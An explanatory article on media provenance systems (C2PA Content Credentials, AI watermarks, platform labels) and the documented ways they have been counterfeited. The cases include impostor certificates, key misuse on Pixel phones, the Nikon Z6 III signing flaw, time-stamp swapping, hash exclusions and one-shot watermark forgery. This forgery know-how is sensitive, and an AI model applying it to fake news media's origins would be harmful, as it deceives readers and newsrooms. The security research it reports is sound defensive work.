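# Can watermarks, Content Credentials and verification labels survive counterfeit verifiers?

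## The signals, the institutions behind them, and how each can be counterfeited

Content provenance is information about where a picture, video or sound recording came from and how people or software have altered it since. Camera makers, AI companies, newsrooms and online platforms attach this information as signed records inside the file, patterns hidden in the pixels or sound, visible marks, and labels beside a post. Demand for these signals has grown as AI-generated media have become harder to tell from camera footage. Provenance signals help newsrooms guarantee the authenticity of material from trusted sources, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) describes as a complement to giving journalists better tools for spotting manipulated material.

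The best-known technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on an earlier Adobe initiative and on Project Origin, an effort by the BBC and Microsoft. The coalition publishes an open specification for signed provenance data. These data are publicly known as Content Credentials and usually appear behind a small "Cr" icon. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to produce them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Nikon and Canon have followed. It also lists laws in China, South Korea, the European Union and California that call for marks on AI-generated content. The study comes from Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, so its recommendations of C2PA's methods are not independent.

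All these signals depend on trust in a verifier, which here means any party or tool that people rely on to show where content came from, such as a camera that signs its pictures, a company that issues certificates, a checking website, a platform, a newsroom or a fact-checker. A counterfeit verifier is an imitation or misuse of a verifier's name, mark, key, website or tool, intended to make people or software trust the result.

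Suppose a photographer for a fictional newspaper, the Eastmoor Courier, photographs a bridge that has just collapsed in a flood. An editor crops the picture, the newspaper publishes it, and readers see it on social media.

### From the camera to the newsroom

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses a camera photograph as its example. The camera computes a hash of the picture, which is a short string of characters that a fixed formula derives from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. C2PA's explainer compares the file and its record to two puzzle pieces that fit only each other.

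The camera then writes a set of statements, which C2PA calls assertions, including details of the camera, a thumbnail of the image and the hash. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number with a matching public key that anyone may hold. Anyone with the public key can check that the resulting digital signature fits the claim, and the check fails if the claim is later changed. Nobody can produce a fitting signature without the private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file.

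A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate ties the key to a named person, company or product. Certificate authorities issue certificates after checking the applicant. On the web, as C2PA explains, an authority confirms that an applicant controls a site's domain name before issuing a certificate for that site. But anyone can make their own certificate, so checking software carries a trust list of the certificate authorities whose certificates it accepts. If someone else obtains the owner's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires.

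C2PA maintains its own trust list, which conforming software must include and may supplement with others. C2PA (2025) describes a conformance programme, open to the public, that assesses certificate authorities and the products that create or check credentials. A camera or app can reach different security levels under this programme, and the certificate authority records the level in the certificate.

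In the case of the bridge, the certificate identifies the camera. C2PA notes in its security guidance that, since version 2.0 of the specification, the core trust model has covered the hardware and software that sign, and no longer people or organisations. The Courier's name can still appear through an extension. One such extension, specified in *Identity Assertion*, lets a photographer or newspaper sign chosen statements with their own credential, independently of the camera's signature. C2PA leaves it to the identity scheme to establish that the name is genuine.

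At the newspaper, the editor opens the picture in software that supports the standard. The software validates the camera's manifest, records the result, lists the original as an "ingredient" and adds a new signed manifest that describes the crop. The edited file does not usually include the original pixels, so a later reader cannot recompute the original's hash and has to rely on the editing software's record of that check. If the editor had cropped the picture in a program without C2PA support, the history would have a gap, and according to C2PA, whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the missing step.

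### How a validator checks the file

A validator is software that checks a manifest and reports the result. C2PA does not fix the order of every check, but the checks on the bridge picture can be summarized in four steps.

1. Find the manifest. The validator looks inside the file and then, if necessary, at linked locations. Where it finds a series of manifests, it starts from the latest.
2. Check the signature. With the public key from the certificate, the validator confirms that the claim has not changed since signing. It also confirms that each assertion matches the hash that the claim holds for it.
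3. Check the signer against the trust list. The validator follows the certificate to the authority that issued it, and from there to any higher authority, until it reaches one on the list. It also compares the signing time with the certificate's dates and looks for evidence of revocation.
4. Compare the file's hash. The validator recomputes the hash from the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest. A mismatch means that someone has altered the picture, or that the manifest belongs to another file.

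The revocation check is less strict than the others. If the manifest contains no usable revocation record, the validator can query the certificate authority online, but C2PA makes this optional because the query can reveal to an observer which file the reader is examining. A validator that skips the query records the omission and continues, so it can accept a certificate that the authority has already revoked.

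C2PA grades the result of checking a manifest. A "well-formed" manifest has no format errors. A "valid" one also has a matching signature from a certificate that is in date and not revoked. For a "trusted" one, the certificate must also lead back to an authority on the trust list. Only the "trusted" grade distinguishes a camera maker's signature from one that a stranger made with a self-issued certificate.

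Readers see almost none of this. C2PA's design guidance recommends showing an icon first, then a compact summary that includes the signer and, if there is one, a trusted time-stamp.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and labels

Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip manifests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, so the bridge picture may well reach social media without one. Other signals can survive these steps.

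An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound of a file that a matching detector can read. An encoder adds it by changing the content slightly, and a robust design survives some editing. AI companies use these watermarks to mark their systems' output. C2PA also uses them to recover lost manifests. The watermark carries an identifier, which software uses to fetch a copy of the manifest from an online repository. A visible watermark is a logo or a line of text laid over the picture.

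A fingerprint leaves the image unchanged. Software computes a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the image, so a slightly edited copy produces the same or nearly the same value. The software then searches a database for matches. Because the matching is approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

A platform label is a notice such as "AI-generated" that a social media company displays with a post. The company may base it on a manifest, a watermark, the uploader's declaration or an automated guess, and the label's wording rarely shows which.

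| Signal | Whose word it rests on | What a genuine one shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | The signer, and the authority that issued the certificate | This signer made these statements about this file, and the signed parts are unchanged |
| Invisible watermark | The company that controls the encoder and detector | This file, or an earlier version of it, passed through that encoder |
| Visible watermark | The owner of the logo or text | The owner chose to mark the picture |
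| Fingerprint match | The operator of the database | The file closely resembles one in the database |
| Platform label | The platform | The platform has some reason to believe the stated origin |

### Provenance and truth

If a picture of a collapsed bridge arrives with its manifest intact and passes every check, the reader knows which product signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed, but not whether the bridge fell down. C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone cannot show that content is true, accurate or factual.

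C2PA's threat model, its catalogue of possible attacks, includes pointing a signing camera at a high-definition television, which takes no technical skill. The camera correctly records and signs what came through the lens, but viewers mistake a picture of a screen for a picture of an event. Statements in a manifest have the same weakness. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a manifest that credits a human author can be cryptographically valid even when an AI model generated the pixels. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) stresses that verification also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

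Some of the confusion comes from the word "authenticity" in the coalition's name. C2PA defines it narrowly, as a set of facts about content that software can verify as free from tampering. Most people would probably take an "authentic" photograph to show what really happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the specifications, states that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity and that some promotional material has suggested more than the technology delivers. The study also finds the narrower technical guarantees incomplete.

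For Young and colleagues, trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. This is sensible, and newspapers have always relied on something similar, but it makes the signer's identity the most valuable part of the system. A forger who can impersonate the signer may not need to attack anything else.

### Five points of attack

The bridge at Eastmoor is standing, but a forger has an AI-generated image of it in ruins and wants readers to believe that the Courier took the picture. At the key sizes and hash lengths that C2PA requires, the forger cannot practically calculate the newspaper's private key from its public one or build a file to match an existing hash. The forger can avoid both problems by counterfeiting the signer's name, the signing key or device, the watermark, the checking tool or its displayed result, or the newspaper's public face.

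A forger may be able to get a newspaper's name on a certificate just by applying for one. An earlier version of C2PA's security guidance describes a "name collision", in which a news site has a certificate from one authority and an impostor gets one in the same or a similar name from another, without either authority noticing. A reader who doesn't know which authority the Courier uses sees "Eastmoor Courier" with a trusted result and looks no further. An impostor can also imitate the name with lookalike letters from another alphabet. Or the forger can take a real Courier photograph with its manifest in place, paint in the ruins and sign the edit with their own legitimate certificate. The history then lists both signers correctly, but a hurried reader credits the newspaper with the whole picture. All the signatures in these cases are genuine. C2PA advised displaying the full chain of certificates,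 which helps an investigator but is a lot for someone scrolling through a feed to check.

If the forger wants the Courier's exact credential, the key is the target. A person who steals a signing key can sign any file as its owner. Those manifests pass validation, C2PA warns, until the authority revokes the certificate and news of the revocation reaches the reader's software. The harm stops at that one signer, since a stolen key does not let the thief sign as anyone else. Theft is not the only route, though:

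- The forger can deceive a certificate authority into issuing a key.
- The forger can slip extra statements into a legitimate signing service. In C2PA's example, a false identity enters a camera's signing process, and viewers assume that the manufacturer checked it.
- The forger can feed the generated image into the circuit between a camera's lens and its processor, and the camera signs it as a photograph.

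Young and colleagues consider cameras and phones much weaker than cloud services in this respect. A data centre guards its keys behind many layers of security, and its administrators have every reason to keep the signing service honest, whereas the owner of a camera may be the attacker. They think a conventional offline device cannot support high-confidence results unless it has a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware. If a compromised certificate cannot be revoked, C2PA may have to remove the authority behind it from the trust list, and every manifest that depends on that authority, including honest ones, then loses its standing.

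Watermark forgery means putting a valid-looking watermark on content that the watermark's owner never marked. A forger tries to reproduce the watermark's pattern, and a detector can report whether that pattern is present but cannot identify who put it there. For example, an AI company's watermark forged onto a genuine photograph of a ruined bridge would make a real disaster look AI-generated. Young and colleagues call attempts to make real content appear synthetic, or synthetic content appear real, "reversal attacks".

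A forger can also exploit watermarks that lead to stored manifests by copying the identifier from a genuine Courier photograph onto the fake. Software that follows the identifier then retrieves the newspaper's real manifest and signature. C2PA lists this attack and its reverse, in which a genuine picture leads to a malicious manifest. Comparing hashes exposes the stolen manifest, because the fake file does not match it. Young and colleagues therefore give a watermark high confidence only if it points to a manifest whose hash fits the file exactly. The rule is sound, but a platform that merely recompresses the Courier's genuine photograph also breaks the match, and a tool that follows the rule then has nothing to show the reader.

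So far the reader's validator has been genuine, but the forger can replace that too, with a website that copies a well-known checking service and approves whatever the forger uploads. An easier method, which involves no checking software, is to paste a "Cr" icon and an invented summary panel beside the fake bridge and post the result as a screenshot. C2PA's threat model describes a more technical attack, in which the forger hides program code in a manifest's text fields. A badly built web page runs the code, and the genuine checker then displays false signing information.

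The "Cr" icon is a security indicator, an interface sign meant to tell users that something is safe or genuine, but anyone can draw one. C2PA's trust model specifies the parties to signing but leaves out the consumer, so the cryptography covers the path from the signer to the validator but not how the result is displayed to the reader. Readers also cannot easily learn what a real result looks like, because C2PA allows other icons or plain text in place of its own icon, and Young and colleagues found that platforms display provenance in vastly different ways.

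The forger may also ignore the file and imitate the newspaper itself. They could copy the Courier's website at a slightly different address, email other newsrooms in the name of its picture editor, or display a fact-checker's logo with the word "verified" underneath. Campaigns of this sort have already copied real news organisations. The image needs no manifest or watermark, and a careful reader who checks where it came from will find a convincing but false source. A convincing website and plausible staff can also help the forger trick a certificate authority, which C2PA counts among the attacks it expects.

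### Removing a signal

Removing a signal deprives the reader of evidence about a file's origin but does not put a trusted name to a falsehood, and Young and colleagues classify it separately from misattribution. If somebody strips the manifest from the Courier's real photograph, the reader can no longer see its recorded history. C2PA does not protect against complete removal, and ordinary uploading often removes the manifest too. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a manifest is evidence when present, but its absence indicates nothing. On whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", and adds that they should assume nothing from the absence alone.

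Removing a watermark or manifest matters here when it helps a counterfeit succeed. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who generates an image with an AI tool that adds both, then strips them out. The attacker takes a screen capture of the result, signs it with a certificate stolen from someone's device, and adds a statement that a camera captured the scene. The AI tool's marks would have contradicted that statement, but without them the validator finds only the false account of the image's origin and a valid signature. It can still reject the file if someone has noticed and reported the theft and its information about trusted signers is up to date.

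## Security analysis of Content Credentials and forgeries of trusted signers

The optional revocation check does the widest damage of the faults described in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of Content Credentials. Enis Golaszewski, Neal Krawetz, Alan Sherman and eight colleagues released the paper in April 2026 and revised it in June. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Krawetz, of the forensics firm Hacker Factor, had been publicly criticising C2PA since at least 2024, and Edward Zieglar, another co-author, works at the US National Security Agency.

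The team studied version 2.2 of the specifications, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers model mathematically who sends what to whom and what each party checks, assuming an attacker who can intercept, alter and resend any message but cannot break the signatures or hashes. A program, here the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, works out every essentially different way the exchange could go. If the camera and the validator agree on a fact in all of them, the protocol guarantees that fact. A run in which they disagree reveals a possible attack. The method tests a protocol's design and cannot find mistakes in a particular company's software, so the team also tested real validators.

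They measured C2PA against five goals. Two come from C2PA's specifications, and the team added three that they think any provenance system needs.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file, except in regions that the signer has excluded | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The camera and the validator agree on the time-stamp | The team |
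| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid | The team |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any part of the file, including other metadata | The team |

The team concludes that C2PA meets none of the five goals, but C2PA never promised the last three, and it fails the two it claims mainly because of revocation. A forger who neither holds a signing key nor can use one still cannot alter the protected pixels of the Courier's bridge photograph without invalidating the newspaper's signature.

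### Revoked certificates

The team found that many conforming validators check revocation badly or not at all, and that some accept certificates publicly known to be compromised. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, this fault alone defeats all five goals, because anyone who can still use a compromised key can sign any statement about any file.

C2PA's reason for the rule is privacy. The online query identifies a particular certificate, so it reveals to the certificate authority something about what the reader is looking at. C2PA (2025) includes privacy and human rights, along with security, among the requirements its specifications should meet, and a reader under a hostile government might welcome that protection. But the team points to an older method that avoids the problem. An authority can publish a certificate revocation list, a file of all the certificates it has withdrawn,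 which the validator downloads and searches on the reader's own device, so the authority never learns which certificate was checked. C2PA expressly forbids validators to use such lists. The lists grow long when every camera has its own certificate, and they go out of date between downloads, but neither drawback seems a good reason to ban them altogether.

C2PA's threat documents list the use of a stolen key as a threat, but they also assume that attackers have no access to private keys. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, pointed this out in a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He suggested adding a section on "accepted dangers" to tell readers which attacks the standard does not try to stop.

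### Time-stamps that anyone can replace

A camera's owner can set its clock to any date, so C2PA lets a signer obtain the time from an outside time-stamp authority. The camera signs the claim, sends a hash of the signature to the authority, gets back a signed statement of when the authority received the hash, and attaches that statement to the manifest.

The weakness is that the camera signs before the time-stamp arrives, so nothing it signed refers to the time-stamp. Anyone who has the file can remove the time-stamp and attach another for the same signature. The formal analysis found a run in which the camera and the validator hold different times. The team then replaced the time-stamp on an actual image. The Verify website of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

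An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement time-stamp from one must be later than the original. A forger could still use one to circulate the Courier's real photograph of a flood three years ago with the newspaper's valid signature and this morning's date. A replacement dated after the certificate's expiry should also make a genuine picture fail the check, which would help anyone trying to discredit it. The team proposes that signers include a time-stamped statement in the data they sign, so that nobody can swap it afterwards.

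### Parts of the file outside the hash

C2PA allows a signer to leave some regions of a file out of the hash, partly so that people can delete private details, such as where they took a picture, without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts its GPS data in such a region. The team changed the location in a picture from that phone, and the conforming validator ProofMode Verify did not detect the change and displayed the false location. A forger could change the location on someone's genuine photograph of a ruined bridge in another country to Eastmoor without invalidating the signature. The team proposes handling deletions with additional signatures instead.

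In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, security researcher David Buchanan (2026) used the same feature to exclude an entire file from what its manifest protects. Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket before the draw, obtained a valid signature and time-stamp for the manifest, and edited the winning numbers into the picture after the draw. Everything still validated because the signature and time-stamp did not cover the picture's contents, and as of 2 October 2026 none of the checking tools Buchanan could find reported anything unusual.

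This attack overcomes the limit on replaced time-stamps because it makes new content appear old. It needs a dishonest signer. A stranger cannot widen the excluded region in a picture that the Courier has already signed, because the signature covers the description of that region. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who has already gained use of a trusted key, as Buchanan had in August by a method described below.

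A validator could easily reject files that exclude everything from the signature, but smaller exclusions are harder to judge. PNG files, for example, contain checksums that software must correct after it embeds the signature, so the signature cannot ordinarily cover them. In other places, altering a few bytes might change what the picture shows. Buchanan recommends that C2PA specify the permitted exclusions for each file format and require validators to enforce them. Krawetz had listed large exclusion ranges among C2PA's flaws in June 2025, more than a year earlier.

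### Conflicting validators and the conformance programme

The team also found images that one validator called valid and another invalid, and conflicting reports on whether AI had generated an image. They blame missing information such as version numbers, loose rules, and certification without source code review. An impersonator can exploit the disagreement by sending each victim to a genuine validator that approves the fake, without needing to build a counterfeit one.

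Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates and compares them with US record-retention rules, which require 22 months for election records and two years for political advertisements. If genuine archived files regularly fail, a failed check becomes weak evidence of forgery, and people who handle old files may learn to ignore it.

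C2PA's conformance programme is meant to prevent much of this. Google (2025), which makes phones and issues C2PA certificates, explains that C2PA created the programme because certificate authorities want to serve only genuine apps from trusted developers, and developers want to protect their keys. According to the team, however, certification depends largely on what companies report about themselves, and nobody examines a product's functions or source code. They also found that the programme sets no security requirements for validators, which readers depend on, although it does set them for the cameras and apps that create credentials.

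The team recommends strict revocation checks, time-stamps bound to the content, protection for the whole file, consistent validators and independent security audits. They say version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. They do not list these in their summary, but they still attribute vulnerabilities to every version from 2.2 to 2.4. The altered GPS location also came from a Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and, they report, addressed none of their remaining concerns. In October, Buchanan was still citing version 2.4 for the exclusion rule.

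The team calls C2PA "a promising idea" but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. This advice may be too broad for journalism, since a photo desk that receives a file directly from its own photographer runs less risk than a reader who finds one on social media. But a camera maker's troubles in 2025 support the warning for files from strangers.

### The Nikon Z6 III

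On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6 III camera, making it the company's first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. This C2PA signing service is aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to bypass it. Nikon Rumors published his account on 3 September in *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

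The fault was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends a new picture with one already on the memory card. The camera did not check whether the stored picture came from a camera that signs its images. It signed the blend as its own photograph, even when the new exposure added nothing visible. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the result passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check. Horshack had not broken any cryptography or extracted a key. He called the mode a "soft target", an ordinary feature that could be used to get outside images signed.

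Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. This kept new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud. Horshack's first forgery had been a photograph of a graphic on a screen. In the following weeks he got his camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

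Later in September Nikon emailed everyone registered for the service to say that it would invalidate all the certificates issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the email, which told customers that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers who had adopted the feature early lost their credentials, as Horshack did.

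Most readers did not see the revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (22 September 2025) reports that the available validation tools could check for revocation but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used open-source validator, to make the check automatic. heise online's *Photo news* also reports that other checking sites continued to accept the forgeries. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and on revocation that seems fair, because Nikon does not control other organisations' validators.

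*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* re-examined the pug image in 2026. Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid and another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025 and says that the validators disagreed "over six months later", but the paper itself is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after November. Nikon's email and Horshack's failed checks place the revocation in September, no later than the 22nd, which makes the gap seven months.

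### Use of a key without stealing it

Camera makers sold image authentication long before C2PA. Canon's Original Data Security System was supposed to show whether anyone had changed a photograph, mainly for evidence, accident reports and construction records. In late 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov of ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, extracted the secret key from Canon cameras and used it to sign altered pictures. Slashdot's *Canon's Image Verification System Cracked* reports that Canon's own verification kit accepted them as genuine. In April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had also extracted the signing key from Nikon's image authentication.

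Manufacturers have since moved keys into protected chips, which makes extraction much harder. Google's Pixel phones do this. The Pixel 10's camera app holds Assurance Level 2, the highest level that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines, and was the first widely known test of that level. Lynch and Hanna (2025) write in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that only Android phones can reach it with a mobile app.

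In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) obtained valid Pixel Camera signatures for an AI-generated image and a video without extracting any key. Before Google's servers supply signing credentials, the phone must report whether its start-up software is locked, whether that software is the manufacturer's own, and whether its security updates are current. An attacker who takes control of the running phone through a security flaw can leave all three results unchanged, so the servers still issue credentials. The protected chip keeps the key secret, but it signs whatever the compromised phone sends it.

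Buchanan first did this with a physical attack on the phone's memory. When the post appeared on 25 August 2026, software that gave the same control was already publicly available for fully updated Pixels, and Buchanan had tested it on the Pixel 8a and 9a. YouTube labelled the forged video "captured with a camera". The label disappeared the same day, apparently because Google removed it by hand, and Buchanan posted another forgery.

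Buchanan concludes that nobody can realistically repair C2PA on Android, because updates cannot fix hardware flaws in devices people already own. The evidence is mixed. The original hardware method stopped working on a cheap Samsung phone after a security update, though Buchanan thinks the timing was a coincidence. Software flaws are usually patched eventually, but governments and phone-forensics companies collect unpublished ones, and they are among the parties with the most reason to forge a news photograph.

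Most people would find it hard to make an edited picture look as if it came straight from a Pixel 10. In August 2025, a reporter for Android Authority tried some basic ways of doing this, and they all failed. This difficulty protects against casual pranksters, but it would protect much less if one skilled person signed pictures for paying customers. Nothing in the design would stop such a service until Google identified the phone behind it.

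Apple has since taken a different approach. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode in which the image sensor signs the pixel data. Apple's servers then develop the picture and add the company's signature. Signing at the sensor gives a compromised phone fewer opportunities to substitute an image. Developers discussing the design pointed out that a user can still photograph a screen, and trust in the picture now depends on one company's servers rather than on C2PA's trust list.

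Canon also returned to the field in May 2026, when it began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a C2PA-based system for two of its cameras (Canon, 2026). The system issues certificates, adds trusted time-stamps and checks a picture's history. Getting all this from one supplier is convenient for a newsroom, but an intruder at Canon might be able to counterfeit several kinds of evidence that would otherwise come from separate organisations.

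### Imitation of a signer's name

All the forgeries described so far needed a real signing device or key. The earliest attacks on Content Credentials were simpler, because the forger only typed a famous name into a certificate.

Within weeks of the release of Leica's M11-P in October 2023, an experimenter made a certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG", copied some metadata from a real M11-P picture, and used the certificate to sign a photograph from a Game Boy Camera, a toy accessory from the 1990s. Adobe's Verify website showed Leica as the signer, with the red Leica logo beside the picture. The site appeared to check only the name. Readers could have discovered the fake by comparing the certificate's public key with Leica's, but the website was meant to make such checks unnecessary.

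Technically, this was a fault in the validator. The signature was valid for the certificate that came with it, but the validator had no list of certificate authorities to check that certificate against. Krawetz examined this problem in *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* (July 2024). FotoForensics, Krawetz's picture-analysis site, had received more than 2,500 images with C2PA signatures, and none of their certificates led back to an authority that web browsers trust. Truepic, a provenance technology company, had created its own root certificate and used it to issue certificates for the BBC and OpenAI. Krawetz created a root certificate in the same way and issued certificates in other companies' names. Until about June 2024, when the Content Authenticity Initiative published a temporary list of known certificates, an outside developer could not tell Truepic's certificates from Krawetz's.

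Krawetz thinks C2PA should have used the browsers' list instead of a separate one. This argument is weaker than the rest of the post. Browsers' lists mostly serve to identify websites, and an authority that can confirm who controls a domain name has no special knowledge of cameras. Attackers have also compromised some of those authorities. Krawetz's other complaint, that a small group around Adobe decided whom everyone else should trust, was harder to answer at the time.

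With a trust list, the Leica forgery could not earn the "trusted" grade, but whether that helps depends on what the validator displays. Wagner (2025) found that C2PA's JavaScript library showed little about a signer beyond an organisation's name, and that the Verify website showed no more. Readers can therefore be misled by the name collisions that C2PA describes.

A trust list also fails to help when a listed company signs a stranger's false record. Krawetz's post opens with an AI-generated picture of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, made by an unnamed person. It carries a genuine Microsoft signature, from a certificate on the temporary list, and falsely credits an Adobe Stock photograph by Deng Xiaoping. The Content Authenticity Initiative's website reported no problem and did not indicate that AI had made the picture. In another example, Krawetz forged a Nikon record and then had a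 Microsoft service add its own signature. Microsoft's signature was valid, but nobody at Microsoft had checked the history it covered. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes a related attack, in which a forger replaces a manifest with one that contains altered statements. It also demonstrates valid manifests that contradict the watermark in the same file.

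An impostor who wants the Courier's name on a trusted certificate would have to persuade a listed authority to issue one. The process did not look very formal in April 2025, when Wagner found an email address to which people could send a certificate for inclusion in the known list. The conformance programme has since added an application and an assessment. Krawetz's forgeries do not show how well that screening works, because Krawetz issued the certificates personally, without going through a listed authority. They show that a forger can easily use a false name where no list applies. How hard it is to get a false name on a trusted certificate is much less certain, and it probably varies between authorities.

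Similar names could confuse people even if authorities were careful. Shostack asks whether C2PA means to prevent confusion between two people called John Smith, or between johnsmith@example.org and johnsmith@example.com. He thinks C2PA could require software to display a globally unique name beside the readable one. It could also state what the authority confirmed, and whether the name was valid when the account was opened or when the picture was signed. The Courier's obvious unique name is its web address, but readers would still have to know it.

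## Laboratory attacks that forge AI watermarks

An invisible watermark carries no certificate, so a forger only has to produce a pattern that the detector accepts. The difficulty depends partly on how close a match the detector requires.

### How a detector decides

Many watermarks carry a payload, a string of bits that identifies a company, a customer or a file. Suppose a detector reads 256 bits from a picture and compares them with the expected payload. Compression and cropping corrupt some of the bits, so a detector that required a perfect match would miss many genuine marks. This one counts the mark as present when at least 75% of the bits (192 of 256) match.

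The detector also reads 256 bits from a picture with no watermark, because it always produces an output. If those bits are random, each has an even chance of matching, and on average 128 will match. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a much higher total. For n independent bits, the probability that the share of matches exceeds one half by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With n = 256 and t = 0.25, that gives

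exp(−2 × 256 × 0.25²) = exp(−32) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 1.3 in 100 trillion. The exact probability is roughly fifty times smaller again. A company that compared each picture with a million customers' payloads would have to multiply the bound by a million, and it would still be only about 1.3 in 100 million.

Shorter payloads need a higher percentage of matching bits. To keep false matches below one in 10,000, *VideoMarkBench* (2025) requires 67 matching bits (70%) for a 96-bit payload and 27 (84%) for a 32-bit payload.

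Real detectors can report watermarks in content that has none. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested WavMark, an audio watermark, on 10,000 genuine speech samples. The decoder returned 0 much more often than 1 on unmarked speech, so an all-zero payload matched far more often than predicted by the theory, which treats each bit as a coin toss. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found a larger problem in TrustMark, an image watermark. Its built-in detectors reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They recommend testing for a specific expected payload instead, with a threshold that keeps the theoretical chance of a false match to one in a million.

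Google DeepMind avoids the coin-toss assumption in SynthID, the watermark on Google's AI-generated images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares an image's detection score with the scores of a reserved set of unmarked images. The detector reports a watermark if hardly any of those score as high. This method reflects more accurately what the developers have measured, but a set of n images cannot support a false-positive rate below 1 in n + 1, and the set has to resemble what people actually upload. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector. Five cases do not give an error rate, but they are hard to reconcile with odds of one in trillions.

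### Deliberate matches

Even a correct false-match rate applies only to pictures that nobody has altered to match the watermark. Once a forger has studied a marked picture and altered another to resemble it, the bits read from the altered picture are no longer independent of the payload, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The tolerance that lets a genuine mark survive compression also helps the forger, who can get 64 of the 256 bits wrong and still pass.

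Watermarks are easiest to forge with access to the detector's secret. In most watermarking systems, the detector searches for the same secret pattern that the encoder adds, so anyone who knows the pattern can add it to another picture. Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because being able to check a signature doesn't let someone make one. Someone who has a neural network detector can also forge a watermark, by calculating which small changes to the pixels would push each bit towards the desired value.

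An AI company that gives a newsroom a complete detector therefore also gives it the means to forge the company's mark. Anyone who steals a copy from the newsroom, or receives one from the thief, can forge the mark too. If a forged mark appears on the bridge photograph, the pattern doesn't show which holder of the secret made it. Young and colleagues call a watermark "restricted" when the owner licenses the algorithm or detector to chosen parties such as journalists and platforms. Licensing keeps the secret from the public, but each new licensee could leak or misuse it.

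### Forgery from a single marked image

A forger with no access to the detector can still learn the watermark from marked pictures, though early attacks needed many. Averaging about a hundred pictures with the same payload blurs out their subjects and leaves the common pattern. Other methods trained a neural network on thousands of examples. Companies could make these attacks harder by changing the payload from one user or day to the next.

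*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to forge a watermark from a single marked picture. The researchers, from Meta and ETH Zurich, assumed that the forger has no access to the watermarking software, the detector or an unmarked copy of the picture. They trained a model to score clean photographs higher than photographs with artificial waves, lines and noise. The training included no real watermarks, but the model could estimate which faint patterns in a marked picture did not belong there. The researchers then transferred those patterns to other pictures.

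They tested the method on post-hoc watermarks, which an encoder adds to a finished picture. They marked 100 photographs from SA-1B, a large public image collection, with each of four schemes, and transferred the estimated marks to another 100 photographs. The table gives the average share of payload bits that the genuine decoder read correctly from the forgeries. Random guessing would get about 50% of the bits right.

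| What the forger has | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marked image | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% |
| 100 marked images with the same payload, for averaging | 100% | 91% | 61% | 59% |
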